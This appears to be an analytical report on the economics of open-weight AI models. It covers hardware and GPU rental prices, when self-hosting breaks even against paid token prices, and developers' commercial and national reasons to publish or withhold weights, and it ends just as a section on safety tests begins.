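Ordinary PC memory cost roughly five times as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* compared average US prices for six kits of DDR5, the type that new PCs use. The increases ranged from 355% to 485%, all below the 500% in the headline. A 64-gigabyte kit went from $191 to $1,118. The spot price of DDR5 chips rose another 1.7% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

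The increase hurts hobbyists who run very large models from ordinary memory. The home machine that ran K3 at four tokens per second had 768 gigabytes. At the price of the 64-gigabyte kit, that much memory cost about $2,300 in August 2025 and $13,400 a year later. (Servers use a different kind of module, so the exact sums would differ.)

On 2 October Nvidia introduced a version of its DGX Spark desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, starting at $4,999. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) presents it as a cheaper option for people who can manage with less memory. The computer can hold a model of about 100 billion parameters in four-bit form. K3's weights would fill 25 of these machines, which would cost about $125,000.

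Companies that order data-centre servers can't be sure of the final price. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 23 November 2026) reports that server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts. The memory shortage has also tripled the cost of servers that combine ordinary processors with a lot of memory, though financial firms are still paying the higher prices.

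The accelerators are expensive too, but renting them out recovers their price quickly. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) cites an estimate by Ornn, which publishes rental prices, that nine months of rent covers the purchase price of an Nvidia B200. Assuming the chip is rented around the clock at Ornn's rate of $8.92 an hour, that implies a price of about $59,000, or $470,000 for eight. A firm that will need a server constantly for several years should therefore find buying cheaper than renting by the hour, even after paying for electricity and a building. But it also takes the risk that next year's best open-weight model won't fit on the server it bought.

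### Why rental indexes disagree

Chip rents fell in 2025 and rose in 2026. According to TrendForce, one of Nvidia's older chips rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later that year. Demand then exceeded supply, and according to Ornn, the hourly rent for a B200 rose by 40% in the three months to early December 2026.

The table shows rents on 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column comes from Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* and shows how much less a customer paid per hour in late summer if they committed to five years instead of one month.

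| Nvidia accelerator | Rent per hour | Eight-accelerator server, per hour | Five-year price as a share of the one-month price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $23.60 | 60% |
| H200 | $6.88 | $55.04 | 44% |
| B200 | $9.52 | $76.16 | 54% |
| B300 | $10.85 | $86.80 | 54% |

Other indexes gave different rents for the B200 at about the same time. Ornn reported $8.92, the data company S&P $8.24 and SemiAnalysis $6.62. The highest of the four figures is 44% above the lowest.

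One reason is that some indexes use advertised prices and others use completed deals. In mid-October, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, but an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure counted 36 listings equally. The rental index gave more weight to high-volume deals, and big customers usually pay less.

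Contract length matters even more. Ornn's August figures put a three-year B200 contract at 69% of the one-month price and a five-year contract at 54%. Together, these figures imply that the fourth and fifth years cost about 31% of the one-month price, so the market already expected B200 rents to fall by more than two thirds as newer chips arrived. Ornn's analysts produce these figures, and nobody is obliged to rent at them.

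Indexes also cover different sellers. Most of the data comes from smaller cloud companies, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google do more of their business through long contracts. In 2025 these three mostly held their rates steady while smaller rivals cut theirs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines posted prices from large and small clouds with surveys of contract prices, which may be why its B200 figure is the lowest.

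On-demand prices are the relevant ones for someone who wants one server next week, but a host that plans to serve open-weight models for three years should look at contract prices, which can move in the opposite direction.

### Did rents collapse in November?

On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Its main finding, as summarised in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), was that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. One cause was a new American export rule, which left more chips for customers in the US. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand.

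Other evidence also suggests that chip rents have fallen. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had leased B200s and B300s on three- to five-year terms at 20% below October's average rent. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Ornn's index of completed deals had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200 since early November.

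The companies that compile the indexes were calmer. Сизов quotes Ornn's head of markets, who called the fall in on-demand rents a one-time dip after the export rule, and Silicon Data's head of research, who had seen no effect on demand. Despite the fall, the average B200 rent was 10.9% higher in November than in October. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said large training clusters were still becoming more expensive.

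Both accounts can be right, because the 30–40% fall applies to multi-year contracts and the index makers were mostly describing short rentals. A customer who expects cheaper chips in 2028 will pay less for a contract that runs until then, even if every chip is in use today. But the 30–40% figure is uncertain, because the only named tenant reported a fall of 20%. By early December, short-term rents had slipped from their peak but were still well above their August level, so the fall had not yet made self-hosting cheaper than it was in the summer.

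### Who can get accelerators

Rental prices mean little to a customer who can't find a server to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares the search for accelerators in early 2026 to booking seats on "the last flight out". In mid-2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia servers by 20%, according to the newsletter Arpu. Even old chips were nearly sold out. Tenants occupied 90% of the A100s that Ornn tracks in September, up from 74% in March, although the number on offer had grown by 13%. (The A100 dates from 2020. Ornn doesn't establish that demand for open-weight models filled them.)

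Before SpaceX cut its chip rents in November, it charged small customers at least a quarter more per chip than it charged Anthropic and Google. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* reports that the cut removed this difference. That may help self-hosters more than any change in the average rent, because a firm that wants one or two servers pays the small customer's price.

More capacity is becoming available. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. That is enough for 6,250 servers, each able to run Kimi K2.6 for $40 an hour, though SpaceX may prefer a few large tenants. Some AI start-ups are also renting out servers they don't need (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these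 firms signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and must pay even when they aren't training anything. The sellers aren't all failing companies, since one earns tens of millions of dollars a month.

Supply should also grow. In June JPMorgan estimated that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. Nvidia has promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing capacity from certain smaller clouds if they can't earn enough from it, which encourages them to keep adding servers. But the new chips can't be used until there are data centres to house them. Investors disagree about whether rents will rise or fall. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, said that if the report of falling rents was true, the fall had only begun. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund has a large stake in Anthropic, expects rents to reach hundreds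 of dollars an hour as AI speeds up its own development.

### Token prices kept falling

Customers who pay by the token don't need to find a server, and their prices have fallen for years. Mozilla calculated in September that the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality cost about a sixtieth of what one had cost 45 months earlier, equivalent to a threefold fall each year. In July, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said inference costs at equal quality were falling about 60-fold a year, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. Mozilla's rate is the better guide for a customer's budget because Mozilla tracked what sellers charge, while Patel was describing what it costs to run models in his firm's tests.

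On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase in an open-weight model's list price that Mozilla had recorded. Its customers could look for another company hosting the same model, whereas a closed developer's customers would have had to pay more or change models. In September Ornn found 18 to 22 companies selling each of several popular open-weight models on OpenRouter, and the most expensive charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Some of the cheap hosts may be slower, less reliable or more heavily quantised, so the price difference may not all be a saving.

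Average prices kept falling despite DeepSeek's price increase. In November customers bought 79% more tokens than in October at an average price 39% lower, so they spent only 8% more. Much of the growth went to two cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash, so part of the fall came from a shift toward cheaper models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the year's fall to cheap open models and a price war between two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. By Parekh's figures, those two companies' token prices have dropped 49% since late August.

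The best open-weight models cost less than the best closed ones, but they still aren't cheap. Kimi K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. It also found that an open-weight model could come within two index points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If that model was K3, Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

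A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it needs more tokens for the same job. Ornn therefore compared the cost of completing a task on eleven open-weight and eight closed models. The cheapest open-weight model that reached a given score typically cost about a fifth as much as a comparable closed one. At some scores a closed model was cheaper, and no open-weight model reached the highest scores. Many customers of closed models pay less than list price, because a subscription includes an allowance of tokens for a flat fee.

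### When a rented server pays for itself

A self-hoster pays for every hour, busy or not, while a host's customer pays only for tokens. The two cost the same when the self-hoster uses this share of the server's capacity:

*hourly hardware cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × API price per token)*.

A result of 40% means the server must run at 40% of its capacity or more for self-hosting to break even. A result above 100% means self-hosting costs more even at full capacity.

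Renting a server with eight B300s to run K3 costs $86.80 an hour. In Openzeka's test with 64 simultaneous users, such a server generated 1,759 tokens per second, or 6.33 million an hour. The questions were as long as the answers, so it also processed 6.33 million input tokens an hour. At K3's launch prices, a host would charge $95 for that output and $19 for the input, or $114 in total. The break-even share is therefore 76% of that volume (86.80 ÷ 114).

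Rent normally includes electricity and cooling, but not staff. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year and spends half their time on the server adds $11.40 an hour to the cost.

| Rent for the server, per hour | Break-even share, rent only | With half an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $43.40 (half the November rent) | 38% | 48% |
| $52.90 (estimate for a three-year contract) | 46% | 56% |
| $86.80 (28 November) | 76% | 86% |
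| $173.60 (double the November rent) | 152% | 162% |

The estimate for a three-year contract sets the price at 61% of the one-month rate, which was Ornn's ratio for the B300 in September. Such a contract commits the firm to about $1.4 million in total, and K3 will be out of date long before the contract ends.

Staff who work 40 hours a week can use the server for at most 24% of the time, which is too little in every row of the table. A company could also run jobs overnight, such as processing documents. Alternatively, it could rent a server by the hour and return it each evening, but it would then have to find a free one every morning and spend most of an hour loading the model. About 140 people would use 76% of the server's capacity if each consumed 50 million tokens a month, like the heavy user in Dugan's estimate, and half of those tokens were input.

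Longer inputs can change the result, because a server reads text much faster than it writes it. In SemiAnalysis's K3 benchmark, each B300 processed 6,083 tokens per second, input included, while giving every user 50 tokens per second. At that rate, eight chips would process 175 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.50 per million. K3's lowest launch price was $3, so the break-even share would be at most 17%. However, coding agents resend much of the same text at every step, and hosts usually give large discounts for repeated text. If these discounts cut the average price to $1, the break-even share would be 50%. A company running a great many agents at once therefore has a much better case for its own server than one whose staff ask short questions.

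Smaller models can run on older, cheaper chips. Ornn estimated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters, using September rental prices. At full load, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on an A100 and $0.27 on the newer H100, though the two chips ran different software. Under more realistic conditions, the A100's cost rose to $0.29. That adjustment raised costs two- to threefold across the four chips Ornn compared, so break-even shares based on a server's maximum speed are too optimistic.

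### A small model at home

A $4,999 DGX Spark bought to run Gemma 4 26B-A4B and kept for three years costs 19 cents an hour. If it matches the 85 tokens per second that GMI Cloud reports for consumer hardware, it generates 306,000 tokens an hour. Those tokens would cost 4 cents at $0.13 per million, the average that US companies pay for open models in Menlo's survey. The break-even share is almost 480%, so buying the machine costs more than paying per token even if it runs constantly.

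Electricity adds 3 cents an hour, assuming 200 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is three quarters of what the tokens are worth. An hour of maintenance a month, valued at $50, adds 7 cents an hour. Even without maintenance, a host would have to charge $0.72 per million tokens to break even on a home machine running nonstop, or $1.34 if the machine cost twice as much. The $0.13 average includes cheap input tokens, so it somewhat undervalues the machine's output, but even five times that average is $0.65, below both break-even prices.

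Someone who already owns a gaming PC avoids the purchase cost, but if the PC draws 300 watts, its electricity costs 4.5 cents an hour, slightly more than the tokens it generates in that time would cost at the average price. Running several requests at once would lower the cost per token, but few households have enough work for that. People have good reasons to run models at home, such as privacy or working without a connection, but it rarely saves money.

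### Who gains from expensive hardware

Expensive hardware clearly discourages self-hosting. Its effect on competition between open-weight and closed models is less clear, because companies that host open-weight models and companies that own closed ones need similar chips.

Suppose an open-weight model costs a host $0.20 per million tokens in hardware and sells for $0.25, while a closed model costs $2 and sells for $5. If hardware costs double and both sellers pass on the increase, the prices become $0.45 and $7. Switching to the open-weight model then saves a customer $6.55 per million tokens instead of $4.75, so expensive hardware gives buyers more reason to switch. But the host has to raise its price by 80%, and the closed developer by only 40%. The closed developer could also keep its price at $5 and still make a profit, while the host would lose money at $0.25.

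Events since August partly support both arguments. Hardware rents rose while Anthropic's token prices fell by about half, so closed developers evidently did not pass on the cost. DeepSeek, whose prices were much lower, raised them. Yet the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway kept growing after DeepSeek's increase. On Databricks, that share levelled off as OpenAI cut its prices. Customers seem to respond more to the price difference between models than to hardware costs.

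Companies are also economising while tokens get cheaper. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work. This helps open-weight models even if hardware rents fall.

Cheaper hardware would lower the break-even share for self-hosters and let hosts cut their prices. Anthropic and OpenAI would save too, and could use the money to cut prices or train larger models. If hardware costs halved in the example and both sellers passed on the savings, the customer would save $3.85 per million tokens by switching to the open-weight model, down from $4.75. That smaller saving would weaken one reason for customers of closed models to switch.

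The larger uncertainty is how long sellers can keep cutting prices while hardware rents are high. Phillips argues that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and that the gap is growing. If investors stopped covering the losses, closed developers might have to raise their prices, which would send more customers to open-weight models. Hosts could keep selling access to the open-weight models already released, but developers would also need funding to make new ones.

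## Why developers release weights, and whether they will continue

Customers can buy cheap tokens from open-weight models only because somebody paid to train the models and then published the weights. Companies that release weights usually hope to profit in some other way, and several of their reasons for releasing them weaken as their models improve. The record since 2023 suggests that strong open-weight models will keep appearing, but that many companies will hold back their best model or charge large hosts for it.

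### The cost of giving a model away

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta gave away. DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million for R1's base model, but that figure excludes earlier research and test runs. A developer that keeps its weights private can recover training costs by charging more per token than the model costs to run. Once the weights are public, any company with enough accelerators can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the running cost.

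*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter in September 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

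Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $0.20 per million tokens to run. A developer that keeps the weights closed and charges $1.00 per million tokens recovers the training cost after selling 125 trillion tokens. If it releases the weights and competing hosts push the price down to $0.22, it has to sell 5,000 trillion. By Menlo's figures, US companies use about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, so the developer would have to supply all of that demand for nearly two months while competitors sold the same model.

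In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data on models and their adoption to estimate the costs and benefits of openness for developers. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. They conclude that developers are investing in the future, because developers learn from what outsiders build on a model, which makes the next model better and attracts more users.

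That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that companies choose the degree of openness that is most profitable over time. The method attributes any openness that present benefits can't explain to expected future gains. If a company released a model to please its government or to hurt a competitor, the method would count that motive as an expected gain from outside improvements.

### Selling something else

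The most durable reason to give a model away is that doing so helps sell another product. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, sometimes with the training data and recipes, and earns money when people buy its chips to run them. This works as long as most people run open-weight models on Nvidia's hardware. If they moved to chips from AMD or Chinese makers, Nvidia would be paying to help its competitors. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers, so it has a reason not to undercut them too aggressively.

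Cloud companies such as Amazon and Alibaba can make money from any model that customers run on their servers, so they want good open-weight models to exist but don't need to train them. They have little reason to pay for a new model while someone else supplies an equally good one for free, but more reason if the best free models come with licences like Kimi K3's, which requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

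Device makers benefit in a similar way. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple Mac Studios, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, and Apple gets the money for those computers. Meta's own complementary products are its apps. In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to build generative AI into all of them and did not expect much revenue from Llama soon.

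*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) uses this logic to predict how a company's size affects whether it releases its models. A start-up with one small app gains little when outsiders improve its model, so it would rather sell access. A company that owned nearly every use of language models would have so many engineers working on them that outside help would add little. Companies in between gain the most from publishing. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group, because language models have so many uses. In the paper's data, large technology companies were 20% more likely to release a model than other for-profit developers, all else being equal.

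A company has less reason to release a model's weights once it starts selling access to the model. Meta now has a paid API, so releasing the weights of its best model would cost it sales. It had no such sales to lose when it released Llama.

### Taking customers from the leader

A developer that trails the leader has few sales to lose by publishing its weights. The release reaches customers who would never have opened an account, and even if it earns nothing, it can damage the leader by putting pressure on its prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the pressure free alternatives put on the value of closed models about doubled as the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight models roughly halved.

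A developer that catches up loses this reason to release weights, because it then has customers of its own to protect. Habibi found that in past releases, for every 10 points (out of 100) by which a new model beat the best existing open one on a common benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. The data predate DeepSeek R1 and the Chinese releases that followed, so the relationship may be weaker now. Moonshot, for example, has published models that led all other open-weight models by a wide margin.

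### Outside improvements and staff

Publishing a model also gets its developer free work from outsiders. Independent developers of serving software roughly tripled K3's speed for a single user, work Moonshot would otherwise have had to pay its own engineers to do. Habibi compared publication records with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that research-related work by language-model researchers rose significantly after Meta released the first Llama.

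The drawback is that competitors can use the same improvements. Outsiders can also contribute less as models grow. Thousands of people could fine-tune a small Llama at home, but fine-tuning all of K3 takes several data-centre servers. If AI agents took over much of the engineering inside the labs, outside help would be even less useful.

Habibi reviews older research on free software that describes companies publishing code to show off their technical skill. That should help them hire, since researchers like others to see and use their work. But Habibi measured research activity, not recruitment, so the size of this benefit is unclear. It would shrink if closed labs offered much higher pay or much more computing power.

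### National policy

Chinese authorities support AI companies through state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing and data. Taboga warns against attributing any particular model's low price to subsidies, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi says it is probably impossible to work out how much the Chinese labs depend on state support.

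State funding alone doesn't explain open weights, since a government could also fund closed models. Openness helps a government that wants foreign companies to build on its country's technology. American executives make the same argument for US models. When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg asked for lower US barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

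Governments are also customers. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government holding the weights keeps the model even if its supplier changes policy or goes bankrupt. This is a sound reason for a government to want a copy, but a weaker reason for a developer to publish the weights, because it could sell them to a ministry under a private contract. Grogan's larger claim, that open models have already reached the frontier, conflicts with test results from late 2026.

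National support could end quickly if a government decided that published weights helped its rivals or criminals more than its own industry.

### The savings that buyers forgo

Developers might hope for a large market later if buyers could save a great deal by switching to open-weight models. To estimate the saving, Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models still had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open ones $0.23. Among models with similar prices and test scores, the open ones were used 63–88% less.

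For each closed model that customers used from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. For example, Qwen 235B answered 75% of a set of expert science questions correctly and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 answered 67% correctly and cost $2.00. They then calculated what would happen if everyone using the closed model switched to the open-weight one. They repeated this for four benchmarks and for three ways of choosing among open-weight models when several qualified.

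On average, prices fell by 71% and test scores rose by 14%. Nagle and Yue estimated the saving for the whole market by assuming that other buyers behaved like OpenRouter's, who accounted for at most about 1% of spending. They put the 2025 market at $35.1 billion and the forgone saving at $24.8 billion.

The true saving was probably smaller, because the study compared prices per token rather than per task and relied on public tests. Closed developers would also have cut their prices before losing so many customers. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers may be paying for reliability or other qualities that benchmarks don't measure, or to avoid the trouble of switching. They use "dominated" only for models that lose on both price and measured performance.

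Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has since risen from about a fifth to more than 70%. Many of its customers were evidently willing to leave closed models, but needed time or better open-weight models first. Customers elsewhere have been slower to switch. US companies in Menlo's 2026 survey still sent only 19% of their tokens to open models.

A complete switch to open-weight models would shrink the revenue that pays for training new models, unless lower prices made people use AI far more. If buyers had saved the full $24.8 billion, total spending would have fallen to about $10 billion, and hosts would have needed much of that to pay for hardware, leaving less for developers.

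### What investors' reactions show

Share prices are another kind of evidence, because investors lose money when they misjudge which companies will profit. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The table shows the change between the first and last closing price in each period.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
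|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |

R1 was cheap to use and, by DeepSeek's account, cheap to train, so investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. K3, by contrast, cost about as much as some leading closed models. Taboga argues that K3 hurt companies selling the same thing as Moonshot, above all Z.ai, whose GLM 5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model until then. Alibaba also publishes models, but it earns money from cloud computing and other businesses too, and its shares hardly moved.

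Taboga does not try to separate the effect of either model from other news. Both periods fell in an earnings season. In July, investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the July period ended, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor that had promised to open its model. Some of the same losses might have followed if K3 had been closed.

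Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so investors were wrong to fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips. Weekly use of closed models from the four largest US labs also grew nearly fortyfold on OpenRouter between January 2025 and July 2026, although their share of tokens fell from 64% to 23%.

Bond prices are harder still to interpret. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied the releases of 23 open and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025, tracking the yield on long-term US government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

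Investors may have expected open-weight models to spread the benefits of AI more widely and speed up growth, which would tend to raise yields. They may instead have expected many companies to borrow to build their own AI systems. Or the open releases may have coincided by chance with other news that pushed yields up. The analysis can't separate these explanations, and in some of Björkegren's checks the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust and did not depend on how capable the model was or whether a Chinese lab made it. The sample excludes Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

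These share prices reflect expected profits, not how much people will use open-weight models. If open-weight models took over the market and drove the price of AI services down to running costs, their developers' shares could collapse even as usage soared. The fall in Z.ai's share price is therefore little evidence of whether open weights will dominate, but it shows that investors doubted Z.ai could make money against a stronger competitor.

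### What companies have published and what they have kept

Meta has changed course more than once. It offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights a week later. By July Meta had made Llama 2 openly downloadable. Two years later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more closed than its paid rivals.

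Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. In October it published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them per token. Glimmer has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, but the larger model has Meta's own licence with "limited commercial terms". Meta kept its newer and stronger Muse Wonder closed. Speaking for Meta, Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

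Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* says Meta's purpose is to stop a few institutions from controlling superintelligence. If that were Meta's main motive, its strongest model would be the most important one to publish. Its conduct fits the commercial explanation better, because it gives away a model that helps it compete with other open-weight developers and keeps the one it can sell. Safety may also play a part. Zuckerberg promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

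OpenAI went through a similar change much earlier. It published its first GPT model with the code, released GPT-2 in stages, and withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its later flagship models. In August 2025 it released the gpt-oss models, which were small enough to run on modest hardware and so posed little threat to sales of its best model. Google does the same with its Gemma models. Both companies can take users from Chinese developers at the cheap end of the market without giving up much revenue.

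Alibaba has followed the same policy at times. In 2025 it published many Qwen models but sold access to its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. In July 2026 it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which Tunguz listed among the open releases expected over the following weeks. Opening a model of that size would be a departure from that policy, and Alibaba can afford it more easily than a start-up because it also rents out the servers.

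Moonshot is the important exception because it publishes its best models. But it tightened its terms between K2 and K3, and now requires agreements from large hosts. It can use these agreements to charge a fee, which would solve much of the problem of recovering the training cost. The agreements may also weaken the competition between hosts that makes open-weight models cheap. Soon after K3's release, most of the other hosts on OpenRouter charged exactly the same price as Moonshot.

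Most large companies publish a model one step below their best. If Moonshot had done the same and withheld K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early November would have scored 14 points lower on Artificial Analysis's index. In Europe, Mistral has also released a large model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, which Kitson describes as a challenge to the Chinese lead in open weights.

### Money and chips in China

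Moonshot's revenue is small for a company that trains models near the frontier. It was running at $300 million a year in June 2026, and Anthropic's revenue is more than 200 times that. In July, Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annualized June revenue.

Hosts may be receiving much of the money that customers spend on Kimi. Menlo's September survey implies that US companies spend roughly $4.5 billion a year on open models, with 61%, or about $2.7 billion, going to Kimi. That would be nine times Moonshot's revenue in June. The $4.5 billion is a rough estimate, and Moonshot's own sales may have grown a great deal by September because K3 launched in between. Still, a gap this large would explain why Moonshot wants agreements with hosts.

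Z.ai is publicly traded, so it can raise money by selling shares. But a company whose shares have lost a third of their value must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it could begin without convincing outside investors that free models would make money. A rich owner can fund releases for years, but can also stop them at any time.

Closed labs have another advantage: they already sell to the customers who pay most. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that these labs have started with the top end of office work and that the economy around open models will take far longer to develop. If so, developers of open-weight models need investors who are willing to wait.

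US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which affects both training and serving models. Taboga attributes part of R1's efficiency to engineers working around the shortage. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out, and its service produced 33 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's test, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5.

A shortage of chips makes it harder to train a good model, but it also reduces the sales a developer loses by releasing the weights. If a developer can serve 10 trillion tokens a month and customers want 30 trillion, publishing the weights lets other hosts serve the remaining 20 trillion. The developer loses no sales on those tokens, because it could not have served them, and a licence like K3's lets it collect a fee. But the hosts may also attract some customers the developer could have served.

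This reason to publish weights would weaken if Chinese chipmakers caught up or the US relaxed its chip export controls. Moonshot could then serve all its users itself, and outside hosts would take business from it. Stricter controls would strengthen the reason to publish but make the next model harder to train. Better access to chips could therefore lead to stronger Chinese models but fewer open ones.

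### How far the comparison with Linux holds

People who expect open weights to win often point to Linux, the free operating system that came to run most of the world's servers. Companies that sold competing software feared that a free substitute would wipe out their profits, but in Taboga's account, many customers kept paying for a finished product with support, while free software attracted organisations with skilled engineers who wanted to inspect and change the code. Free components also made internet services cheaper to build, which increased demand for related products and services. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud.

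Some of this is already happening in AI. Closed developers sell coding tools, security guarantees and support along with their models, and cloud companies earn money from models that others trained. On this view, open-weight models could become a standard component without putting closed developers out of business.

Open-weight models cost much more to run than Linux, though. A company that installs Linux on a server it already owns pays almost nothing for each additional use, whereas every answer from an AI model takes up time on an expensive accelerator. Free weights remove the developer's markup, but users still have to pay for the hardware. Large closed developers can sometimes run their models more efficiently than a small host can because they have more customers to share each server, an advantage Microsoft never had over Linux.

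People also improve Linux and AI models in different ways. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can submit the correction for everyone to use in the next version, and thousands of these corrections add up over decades. Jamison and Yu point out that people who build on an AI model mostly help indirectly, through fine-tuning data, applications and patterns of use, which the developer may use for its next model. Developers can reuse some earlier work, as Moonshot did when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, but a new generation usually requires another expensive training run, which volunteers can't do in their spare time.

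If every company stopped publishing weights, the existing open models would keep working, and nobody could take them back. But they would fall further behind the best closed models and gradually lose the harder work that customers pay most for.

Companies could share the cost of new models, as many of them share the work on Linux. Habibi cites research on businesses that jointly build an open alternative to avoid depending on a supplier. Twenty companies splitting a $1 billion training run would pay $50 million each, a modest sum for a cloud provider, but a twenty-first company could download the result for free. Some companies also use Linux without contributing, but those that do contribute are usually fixing something they need fixed anyway, at little cost. Sponsors of a training run must spend most of the money before they know whether the model will be good. The most likely sponsors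 are therefore companies like Nvidia and Amazon, which could sell enough extra chips or server time to justify paying for a model by themselves.

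## What safety tests show about downloadable models

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. This protects customers if the developer changes its mind, but it also applies to models that turn out to be dangerous. Hacking is already a practical risk, since the best open-weight model built working attacks on real software in tests from the second half of 2026. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year at hacking, and their safeguards do little to stop a malicious user. The evidence on biological weapons is older and more limited.

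### What the developer gives up

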